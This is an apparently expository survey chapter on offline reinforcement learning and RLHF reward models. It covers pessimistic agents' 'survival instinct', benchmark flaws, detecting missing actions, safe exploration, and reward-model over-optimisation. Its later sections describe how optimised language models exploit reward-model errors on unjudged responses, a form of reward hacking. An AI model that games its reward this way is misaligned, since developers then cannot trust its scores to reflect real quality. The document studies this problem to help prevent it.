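On the medium data, an agent trained on rewards for the opposite of the task scored 91.5, about twice the behaviour policy's score. On the random data, most of the apparent advantage of zero rewards over true ones came from removing the falls. The agents trained on wrong rewards also had some indirect help, because the researchers chose the strength of pessimism for each dataset and reward type by measuring true performance.

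### Why staying within the data can be enough

Li and colleagues attribute these results to both pessimism and the way people collect data. A pessimistic agent assigns a very low value to leaving the data. Suppose that value is −200, $\gamma$ is 0.99, the true reward is 1 per step, and the agent can follow one of two recorded runs. One run leaves the data after 10 steps because the robot falls, and the other lasts 1,000 steps.

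| Reward per step in the data | Value of the 10-step run | Value of the 1,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | −171 | 100 |
| 0 | −181 | 0 |
| −1 (reversed) | −190 | −100 |

The agent prefers the longer run in every case. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and prove that several pessimistic methods, including MOPO and MOReL, have it. The instinct leads to good behaviour if the policies that can stay within the data for a long time are also good at the task. In most of the Hopper datasets, longer runs had higher scores, because a robot that falls stops earning rewards.

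The effect disappears when good and bad policies can both easily stay within the data. Every run of the simulated cheetah lasts 1,000 steps, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. On the cheetah's medium data, CQL scored 57.2 with the true rewards and about 43 with each of the wrong ones. Hopper's mixed data come from many policies and include many ways to stay upright without moving forward well, and the table shows how much ATAC's score dropped there. More varied data can let an agent learn a better policy, but they also make correct rewards more important.

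Missing steps in the data, rather than the rewards, can explain at least one failure in the study. CQL's score on the medium data for the two-legged robot Walker2d fell from 81.4 to 2.0 with zero rewards, but it also fell to 2.1 with the true rewards when the researchers removed the falls.

### What benchmark scores measure

If an agent scores 94 with every reward set to zero, a score of 85 or 95 with the true rewards is not evidence that it predicts rewards accurately. Many comparisons of offline methods, including several described earlier, use Hopper and Walker2d. Some of the differences between methods on these robots may reflect how well each method stays within the data.

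Shin and colleagues found a similar problem in 17 benchmark tasks when they set every reward to zero or to the dataset's average. They judged only five of the tasks suitable for testing learned rewards. With zero rewards, advantage-weighted regression weights every recorded action equally, so it becomes plain imitation. On Hopper's medium data it still scored 964, compared with 1,152 with the true rewards and 18 for a random policy. In a medium-sized maze, where the recorded robot had travelled to random places, it scored 35 with zero rewards, compared with 135 with the true rewards and 45 for a random policy.

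Li and colleagues recommend also training each method on wrong rewards, to separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the data. For each dataset, they divide the best possible score by the gap between that score and the lowest of the three wrong-reward scores. A high ratio means that the rewards hardly matter. If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give a ratio of about 12 for Hopper's medium data and about 2 for its mixed data.

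This test did not include agents that use a learned dynamics model, or Atari games. MuZero Unplugged's Atari scores are harder to explain by a survival instinct, since that agent used no pessimism and its median score was about five times that of imitation.

A survival instinct also makes an agent hard to correct. Li and colleagues warn that if the recorded decisions were prejudiced, relabelling the data with fairer rewards may not remove the prejudice from the learned policy.

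Pessimism also cannot lead the agent to a better unseen action. If we set every reward in the three-action example to zero, a pessimistic agent can only compare how many records each action has, so it chooses A and earns 0.3, slightly less than the behaviour policy. With the true rewards, it chooses B. It avoids C in both cases, even if C is worth 0.9. Li and colleagues' guarantee of near-optimal performance assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does, which is false if the best action is C.

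## How can missing actions be detected, and what data would fill the gap?

The usual way to test a predictor is to set aside part of the data, train on the rest and measure the error on the part set aside. This held-out error can't reveal a missing action, because the action is missing from both parts. A tenth of the 1,000 runs in the three-action example would hold about 90 runs of A, 10 of B and none of C. The predictor that assigns C a value of 0.267 and the one that assigns it 0.567 have the same held-out error, though the first leads the agent to choose B and the second leads it to choose C.

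Holding out all the data for one action works slightly better. If the four-parameter predictor starts at zero and trains on A alone, it predicts 0.15 for B, which averages 0.5. Such a large error gives us reason to distrust the predictor on unseen actions, but we still don't know whether its prediction for C is too high or too low.

When an agent that plans with a learned model earns too little reward, the fault may lie in the model or in how the agent uses it. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that records of the agent's own behaviour may never settle which, however many its operators collect. The model can be exactly right about everything the agent does, while the answer depends on actions the agent hasn't tried.

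### Low error, wrong choice

A model with lower held-out error can plan worse, even when the data include the relevant actions. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of a model that plans routes between two rooms, with one-step errors spanning a sevenfold range. For distant goals, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions, and choosing by held-out error would have picked the worst of the three. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) kept a model's total error fixed while shifting the error between parts of the predicted state, and found that planning success could change sharply.

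One reason is that a single error figure mixes two things. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, restart a simulator from the same state, run several different action sequences, and compare each predicted outcome with the real one. If $e_i$ is the error for sequence $i$ (the prediction minus the real outcome) and $\bar e$ is the average of these errors, the mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

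$$\operatorname{mean}_i |e_i|^2 \;=\; |\bar e|^2 \;+\; \operatorname{mean}_i |e_i-\bar e|^2.$$

The first term is the error that all the sequences share. The second, the response error, is the error in how their outcomes differ.

Suppose three actions move a block to positions 9, 10 and 11. A model that predicts 10 for all of them has a mean squared error of only 0.67, but its predictions can't be used to choose between them. A model that predicts 12, 13 and 14 has a mean squared error of 9 because every prediction is 3 too high. The harm from this shared error depends on the goal. If the goal is at 20, choosing the action with the closest prediction correctly selects the third. If the goal is at 11, the same rule selects the first action, because its prediction of 12 is closest, and the block ends up at 9.

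Min and colleagues tested four kinds of model on four simulated control tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 action sequences from each state. Shared error made up most of the total error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, using the true outcomes to correct only the response error ranked the sequences better than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. But when the researchers executed the chosen actions with another model, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks.

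The study also compared two training datasets that had the same 2,000 starting states per task and the same first actions. Each step of the model covers five steps of the simulator. One dataset repeated the first action for all five steps, while the other varied the action. Training on varied actions lowered the response error on three of the four tasks by 0.026 to 0.065, on a scale where a model that predicts no difference between actions scores 1.

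The benefit to actual control remains unresolved. Across four tasks and two training methods, the change in success rate ranged from a loss of 4.6 percentage points to a gain of 2.2, and all eight confidence intervals included zero. The widest interval ran from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 2.6, so the test could easily have missed a useful effect. The test also did not remove any action entirely, and the models had already trained on other data, so it provides evidence about variety in the actions and only indirectly about unseen ones.

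### Counting the records

When there are few states and actions, the simplest check is to count how often each state-action pair appears in the data. A count of zero identifies a gap, but doesn't show whether the behaviour policy never takes that action or the action is missing by chance. Action C has no records in 1,000 runs, so we can be 95% confident only that the behaviour policy takes it less than 0.3% of the time.

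Counts are much less useful for images or continuous measurements, where nearly every state occurs only once. An analyst must instead measure how far a state-action pair is from the nearest recorded ones, and the result depends on which distance measure is used. Two frames of a game, for example, can look almost identical even though a ghost blocks the way in only one of them.

### Disagreement among models

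Training several models and comparing their predictions requires no distance measure. But models can agree because they share an assumption rather than because the data support their prediction. For example, the straight-line predictors all gave C the same value.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) compared model disagreement with prediction error in a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Three models were trained to predict image features, and their predictions were converted into block positions. On action sequences unlike those in the data, the position error after ten steps rose to 2.6 times its usual size, while disagreement rose to only 1.2 times. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore have greatly understated the extra risk.

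On familiar data, disagreement ranked one-step errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Planning requires this signal over imagined sequences, but by the fifteenth step of such a sequence the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

Most of the study concerns changed physics instead of missing actions. On a slippery floor, the models' error rose to 2.8 times its usual size, while disagreement between them fell by about a quarter. Khan and Šiljak found that the models largely ignored how the block had been moving. Adding more models with the same flaw would not make them disagree. The study used only three lightly trained models and one task, but a fully trained model also ignored the block's motion.

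*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more favourable results. Disagreement was about 13 times higher on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones for one simulated robot, and four times higher for another. However, the paper tested new tasks, such as different levels of friction, rather than new actions in a familiar task. *Beyond Penalization* created unfamiliar actions by adding noise to good ones, and model ensembles often classified the noisy actions as familiar. Disagreement is therefore worth checking, but low disagreement is poor evidence that an unseen action is safe.

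### Estimating how much a policy relies on missing actions

The estimate of support divergence that Sachdeva and colleagues use, 1 minus the average of the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ over the records, needs the logged action probabilities but no reward predictor or dynamics model. It works because the average ratio has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid s)>0}\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\Big] = 1-D(\pi\mid\pi_0).$$

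The behaviour policy's probabilities cancel, which leaves the total probability that the new policy gives to supported actions.

The estimate is noisy when the new policy favours rare actions. For "always B", whose true divergence is 0, each record of B has a ratio of 10 and each record of A a ratio of 0. With 100 records of B among the 1,000, the average ratio is 1 and the estimate is 0. With 90 records of B, the estimate would be 0.1, and with 110 it would be −0.1, which is impossible for a probability. Sachdeva and colleagues give a bound that depends on the smallest supported probability, here 0.1. By that bound, about 18,400 records are enough to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The estimate for "always B" varies less than the bound allows for, so about 3,500 records are enough.

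In experiments with enough data, the average ratio and the true divergence added up to nearly 1 for behaviour policies with different numbers of unsupported actions. But the estimate is an average over all states, so an operator learns how much a policy relies on unsupported actions, but not which of them have wrong predictions. If nobody stored the behaviour policy's action probabilities and an analyst estimates them from counts, the analyst can't distinguish an action missing by chance from an unsupported one.

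### Warning signs in a video model

Hansen and Wang conducted the most detailed recent study of gaps in a large model's data. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 65,600 runs of 210 simulated tasks, such as controlling robot arms and walking robots, solving mazes and playing arcade games. It records the action and reward for every frame. The runs include expert play, random actions, doing nothing and people playing with a keyboard. Hansen and Wang kept ten tasks out of the initial training.

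Their 350-million-parameter model works in three stages. It compresses a frame into an internal code, predicts the next code from past codes and actions by removing noise in steps, and converts the result back into an image. Hansen and Wang describe three kinds of failure:

- In a perceptual failure, the model misdraws the scene before predicting anything, as when it drew the wrong walls in an unfamiliar maze.
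- In an action-ignoring failure, it predicts a plausible future that hardly depends on the action. To detect this, the researchers swap actions between examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the action as ignored.
- In a scene-diverging failure, a longer prediction drifts into impossible events, such as a ball in Pong that reappears in play after a point.

An action-ignoring model is especially misleading for an unseen action, because its prediction can look perfectly normal.

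Hansen and Wang test three warning signals, none of which needs extra training. The round-trip error measures how much a predicted code changes when the model converts it into an image and back. Instability measures how much the prediction still changes during the later steps of noise removal. Seed variation measures how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. All three rise in busy scenes, so they divide each signal by the amount of motion.

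On 9,000 held-out sequences, all three signals had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the quality of the predicted video. The next table shows how well each signal separated tasks with a failure from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
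| Seed variation | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Counting a task's frames was barely better than guessing. Hansen and Wang write that their signals consistently beat motion alone. This is true for ignored actions, but for diverging scenes the difference is tiny, and the round-trip error does slightly worse than motion. The test sequences came from the same 200 tasks as the training data, so these figures don't show how the signals respond to an action absent from that data.

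### Rebalancing old data and adding new data

Long games supplied many more training frames than short tasks, with the 20 largest tasks making up 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued the training with every task sampled equally often. Predicted video improved by 0.88 decibels on average, and predictions became more sensitive to the action. When they rebalanced only the training of the image compressor, sensitivity to the action barely changed, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Rebalancing makes better use of rare records but can't add actions that were never recorded.

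The model needs new data to fill the gap. Hansen and Wang collected 50 runs in each of the ten new tasks and continued training, with a different source of actions each time. In the "curiosity" version, the agent chose actions for which the model's round-trip error was high. The video column shows the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last frame. Planning scores run from 0 to 1, and acting at random scores 0.118.

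| New data | Video quality (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert play | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

On a new task, data from runs in which the agent did nothing improved the video by 13 decibels but made planning worse. These runs show what the task looks like but contain only one action. On ten tasks the model already knew and had seen other actions for, the same kind of data raised the score from 0.256 to 0.316.

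The scores may also have dropped because the planner starts its search from a network that imitates recorded actions, and a network that imitates inaction is a poor starting point. Each task was attempted only three times, so small differences in score are weak evidence.

Hansen and Wang point out that curiosity reached about 90% of the expert score without an expert. However, much of that score was already there before the new data was added. Curiosity raised the score by 0.049 and expert play raised it by 0.086, so the gain from curiosity was a little over half the gain from expert play.

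In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026), random actions were the best source of data in a small grid of four rooms, and near-expert play needed much more data to produce an equally controllable model. But the random runs also started from random positions, so they covered the states as well as the actions. Broader data also helped in a block-pushing task, though the best source depended on the test. New data need to show the missing action in the states where the agent might use it, and random behaviour often never reaches them.

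### How many trials of C?

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of trials that is enough whatever the distribution of rewards. To estimate a mean within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of being further off, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.2 and 95% confidence, this gives 46.1, so 47 trials of C are enough. An error of 0.1 takes 185 trials and an error of 0.05 takes 738. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of trials grows in the same way for any method of deciding reliably between two policies, quadrupling when the difference to detect is halved.

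An agent can need fewer trials to decide whether to use C than to measure its mean accurately. If C's average after 12 trials is 0.1, the same inequality puts its mean below 0.5 with 95% confidence, and the agent can go back to B. An agent that checks after every trial needs a somewhat stricter rule, because each check is another chance for a lucky or unlucky streak to mislead it.

These numbers are for one state. Running 47 trials in each of 10,000 unrelated states would take 470,000 trials. Generalising between similar states reduces the number, but only to the extent that C has similar effects in them.

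### Random actions while recording

Operators who plan to learn from their logs can prevent some gaps by choosing a small share of actions at random. If each random choice is equally likely to be A, B or C, 141 random runs give about 47 trials of C. Even if C is worth only 0.1, all 141 runs together average 0.30, compared with 0.32 under the behaviour policy. They earn about 3 less in total, which is small next to the 320 earned by 1,000 ordinary runs. But with a thousand possible actions, 47 trials of each would take 47,000 random runs.

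Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study how to choose actions when only a limited number of records can be collected. When the designers know neither the rewards nor the policy they will later evaluate, choosing actions uniformly at random gives the smallest worst-case error. When they know both, the best logging probability for an action is proportional to its probability under that policy times the square root of its mean reward.

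For a policy that chooses B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, the formula would give logging rates of 53% for B and 47% for C if C were worth 0.9. But the formula depends on C's value, which is unknown, so in practice designers have to use a rough estimate.

Such estimates can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 possible recommendations and a new policy that chose among the best ten. With 1,000 records from a logging policy that used the ten items with the highest noisy estimates, they could evaluate the new policy as accurately as with 100,000 records of uniformly random recommendations. However, the smaller log contains nothing about the other 9,990 items, so it cannot reveal an excellent item that the estimates missed.

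### Learning by acting again

An agent that has learned from stored data can also briefly resume acting and choose its own trials. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a program that chose its own experiments identified hidden rules after 11.2 steps on average, compared with 14.7 for passive observation. More importantly, passive observation never identified two of the five rules within the step limit, because the situations that would distinguish them rarely came up.

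Theory also suggests that acting should help. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) prove that an agent can learn efficiently by acting whenever some possible dataset would cover every policy well, even if the agent doesn't know which dataset that is. They measure this coverage by the lowest concentrability that any dataset could have. In the three-action example the lowest value is 3, from equal shares of all actions, though the stored data's own concentrability is infinite. The proof assumes Bellman completeness, the property of value functions mentioned earlier.

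Acting on untested predictions can make a policy worse. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) simulated recommendations of 1,000 films, 200 of which never appeared in the 500,000 logged records. Ordinary learning methods with a bonus for variety sometimes did much worse than the policy that had produced the log. A safe version accepted a new policy only if a low estimate of its value exceeded 95% of the old policy's value. This version almost always met the standard but hardly ever recommended a new film.

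Kiyohara and colleagues propose releasing a policy in several stages, so that gains from earlier stages offset losses from later trials of new actions. In the three-action example, always taking B yields 0.18 more reward per run than the behaviour policy. In the worst case, C gives no reward, and each trial of it yields 0.32 less than the behaviour policy. The extra reward from 84 runs of B therefore offsets the loss from 47 trials of C, and after these 131 runs the agent has collected at least as much reward as the behaviour policy would have on average. They report that this approach let them recommend new films without breaking the safety requirement.

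Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for agents that plan with a learned model. The agent adopts a change only if the predicted gain exceeds a bound on the model's error, and otherwise gathers more evidence. On three sets of software-tool tasks, an agent built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 63% of the time without a learned model, 51% when it always followed one, and 92% under this rule.

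Acting corrects a reward predictor only if the agent receives real rewards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) warns that if another learned predictor supplies the rewards in the later stage, cautious offline training can make an agent more likely to exploit that predictor's mistakes.

### Asking people about imagined outcomes

People can sometimes supply a reward without anyone taking the action. The dynamics model predicts what C would lead to, and a person rates the predicted outcome. Shin and colleagues similarly learned rewards from human judgements in the orbiting-robot experiment, but people compared recorded paths rather than predicted outcomes.

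Ratings of imagined outcomes can correct a reward error but not a dynamics error. Suppose C is a combination of two drugs, and the model predicts a quick recovery with mild nausea. A doctor may rate that outcome accurately, but if the combination causes heart failure, the agent learns a high reward for an outcome C doesn't produce. More ratings of the same prediction won't correct it. If the model ignores actions, people would rate much the same future for every action.

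The doctor may also know from other patients or from chemistry that the two drugs interact badly. This is new information about C itself and can be more useful than a rating of the model's prediction.

### When a trial could do harm

Forty-seven trials may be acceptable in a video game but not in a hospital. One safeguard is to give the agent a trusted fallback policy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent tracks the harm it has done so far and a deliberately high estimate of the harm still to come. It switches to the trusted policy when necessary to keep harm within a fixed limit. But the estimate has to be high enough even for actions that nobody has tried, which again requires extrapolation. Switching also doesn't help if the agent has already made an irreversible mistake.

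An average can also hide rare but serious harm. If a treatment kills one patient in 100, there is a 62% chance that 47 trials include no deaths. To be 95% confident that the death rate is below 1%, doctors would need 299 trials without a death. They could reduce the risk by starting with a low dose, but any conclusion about the full dose would then depend on an assumption about how the effect grows with the dose.

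## Do reward models for language models have the same gap?

Reward models largely have the same gap. Developers train chatbots with a reward model, a predictor they fit to judgements of responses that particular language models wrote. Its scores for other kinds of response are extrapolations. Training the chatbot to score highly then favours the responses whose scores are too high. Checking a new response is easier than checking a new action in a hospital, though, because someone can usually judge the response just by reading it.

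The prompt corresponds to the state, and the whole response corresponds to the action. The task ends after one action, so the only possible error is in the reward. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person or another AI model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit the reward model $\hat r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$, to these choices with the same formula that Shin and colleagues used for the orbiting robot.

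There are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, so almost all of them are unseen. That alone does little harm, because most responses resemble others. The kinds of response that nobody judged matter more. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) mentions styles, lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the data.

The support doesn't separate the kinds of response that were judged from the others. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so strictly speaking every policy has a support divergence of zero. But in practice, a response with a probability of $10^{-50}$ will never turn up in the data.

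### Choosing the best of n responses

The simplest planner for a language model draws $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a given response only if that response is among the $n$ draws, which happens with at most $n$ times the response's probability in a single draw. So choosing the best of 16 makes a response at most 16 times as likely as before, and a response that the language model never writes still has zero probability.

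This keeps the planner within the language model's support, but not within the reward model's training data. Suppose a language model has a thousand odd kinds of response, each with a probability of one in a million, and people have judged 100,000 of its responses. About 900 of the odd kinds will be missing from the judged data. If the reward model scores 90 of those above every ordinary response, the planner returns one of the 90 kinds for about 0.14% of prompts with $n = 16$, and for 52% with $n = 8{,}192$.

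The factor of $n$ also limits the reward model's error on the responses that the planner returns. If the average squared error on the language model's own responses is $\epsilon^2$, the average squared error on the returned responses is at most $n\epsilon^2$, so the average size of the error is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and rewards run from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.04 for $n = 16$ and 0.91 for $n = 8{,}192$.

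Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build a guarantee on this. With rewards between 0 and 1 and constants left out, the planner falls short of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\epsilon)}{n} + \epsilon\sqrt{n},$$

provided $n$ is large enough compared with $C$. Here $C$ is the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over the responses that $\pi^*$ gives, and $\pi_0$ is the language model, so $C$ is an average version of concentrability. The first term falls as $n$ grows, because a good response is more likely to be among the draws. The second rises because the reward model's worst overestimates are too. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss really does grow like the second term, apart from logarithms. They also prove that every method must lose at least $\tfrac14\epsilon\sqrt{C}$ in some problem (for $C$ of 16 or more),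 however much it computes.

Their alternative is a pessimistic sampling method that raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. They tested both methods on school math problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models.

| Reward model | Parameters | Lift in accuracy, best of 8,192 | Lift in accuracy, pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
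| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers gave worse results than taking the language model's first answer. This did not happen with the two strongest reward models, and there the pessimistic method gave no improvement. Huang and colleagues reported the pessimistic method's results at its best setting for each case, which gave it an advantage.

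### What a distance penalty protects against

Developers usually go further than selection and train the language model itself to score highly. To keep it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Ackermann and colleagues say this penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. That works if the responses people judged came from the starting model. If they came from another model, a policy can stay close to the starting model and still write responses unlike any that people judged.

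Even when the judged responses did come from the starting model, the KL penalty limits only an average over responses. Suppose the policy moves a tenth of its probability to a kind of response that the starting model writes once in a million times. The KL divergence is then only 1.06. For comparison, the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ selection, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, gives 1.84 for $n = 16$. A penalty loose enough to allow as much divergence as best-of-16 selection therefore also allows one response in ten to be of a kind that nobody has judged.

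Maximising the score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ and then rescales. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a rare response with a score of 1 can become up to 22,000 times as likely. Huang and colleagues' method penalises the chi-squared divergence, which is based on squared probability ratios. At the same $\beta$, no response can become more than 11 times as likely under their method.

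Neither penalty corrects a wrong score for a response that the starting model writes often, and both discourage good responses that it rarely writes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the KL penalty as this kind of tradeoff, one that improves stability but reduces exploration.

### Over-optimisation since 2022

In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised against the imitations. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found the same pattern even in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward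 model.

The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how the result depends on the amount of judged data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A response that appears in no comparison then keeps its average expected reward, so a policy can gain only from responses that someone has compared. As $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, the gain over the starting model is at most

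$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, the limit is $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises it by only 37%. The formula also suggests letting $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$. A smaller allowance wastes data, and a larger one invites over-optimisation.

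To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the judgements of a gold reward model with 70 billion. The comparisons covered up to 1,000 prompts, with 600 responses to each from one language model. They then chose the best of $n$ responses from that model to each of 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any $n$.

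For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of $M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. But $\ln M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the judgements were noisy. So the evidence is strong for slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but weaker for the square root. The experiment increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a kind of response is missing.

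### Scoring another model's responses

Good reward models are expensive to build, so developers often use one that someone else trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a public reward model to score its own language model's responses and collects no new human judgements. The recipe puts this stage last so that training has less time to exploit the reward model's errors.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a reward model can be good at choosing among responses and still work poorly for training a language model. Their benchmark asks reward models to pick the one correct response out of four. They also used 17 reward models to train the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad, and the table shows the other 14. The last two columns average different sets of tasks,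 so their scores can be compared only within a column. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, matching prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, other prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

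The reward models built on Llama Instruct were the best at choosing among 16 responses but the worst of the 14 for PPO training. One would expect this if their errors were on unusual responses, because choosing among 16 can make such a response at most 16 times as likely, whereas PPO can increase its probability far more.

But missing judgements can't be the whole explanation. One Tulu-based and two Llama-based reward models were trained on the same comparisons with the same main settings, yet the language model scored 60.4 with the Tulu-based one and only 54.5 and 55.8 with the Llama-based ones. All three had the same coverage, so the difference must come from how each extrapolates or how well its scores suit PPO. Malik and colleagues call the Llama-based reward models "off-policy", but they varied the model each was built on, not whose responses people had judged.

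Malik and colleagues tested this question more directly by having reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank its own base model's responses slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on the Tulu comparisons, which include responses by Tulu models, also ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on a different set did. A reward model's scores therefore depend partly on whose writing it learned from.

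### Reusing old judgements

Once training has changed the language model, developers can refit the reward model without collecting new judgements. Ackermann and colleagues do this by weighting each judged pair of responses. They divide each response's probability under the new language model by its probability under the old one, as in inverse propensity scoring, and multiply the two ratios to get the pair's weight. They argue that this helps even with unlimited data when the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, because the weights favour accuracy on the responses the language model now tends to produce over accuracy on others.

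On a summarisation task, two rounds of refitting raised a small language model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A large reward model judged the summaries. Three other language models gained 9 to 28 points. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points.

Most of the improvement probably didn't come from the reweighting. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times as likely counted at most 1.4% more. Their method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the language model move further from the original. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also can't add missing records, and neither can rebalancing.

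### Collecting fresh judgements

The more direct remedy is to have people or a trusted model judge what the policy now writes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives an error bound that separates two benefits of new judgements. Adding more of them improves the reward model on the kinds of response it was trained on, and collecting them on responses closer to the current policy's reduces the mismatch between the reward model's training data and what the policy writes.

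Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate how many comparisons this can save in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model covers the target policy. To get within $\epsilon$ of the target, a learner with fixed data needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\epsilon^2$. If it collects a new batch after each update, the number is the sum of two terms, one that grows as $C\log(1/\epsilon)$ and one that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the learner needs about 100,000 comparisons with fixed data and a few thousand with new batches, leaving out constants and the number of features.

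Better coverage in each round reduces the number of comparisons needed. But the first batch must still contain about $C$ comparisons, and $C$ can grow exponentially with the distance to the target. If the fixed data came from a different language model, $C$ depends on how well that model covers the target.

Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length.

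| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Three passes over fixed data | 41.3% |
| One round of fresh responses | 39.8% |
| Two rounds | 43.2% |
| Three rounds | 45.4% |

A fixed reward model supplied the judgements here. The language model can therefore be trained on that reward model's scores for its new responses, but generating more responses can't correct the scores. Kim and colleagues note that if the reward model is wrong, the language model learns the reward model's preferences.

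Sampling from the policy also won't find responses that it almost never produces. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticises the usual procedure for relying only on the policy's own randomness. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of responses, chosen in advance to vary every feature that matters for reward. In theory, two rounds are then enough and $C$ drops out of the bound. But this result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the same assumption that made action C predictable in the two-drug example.

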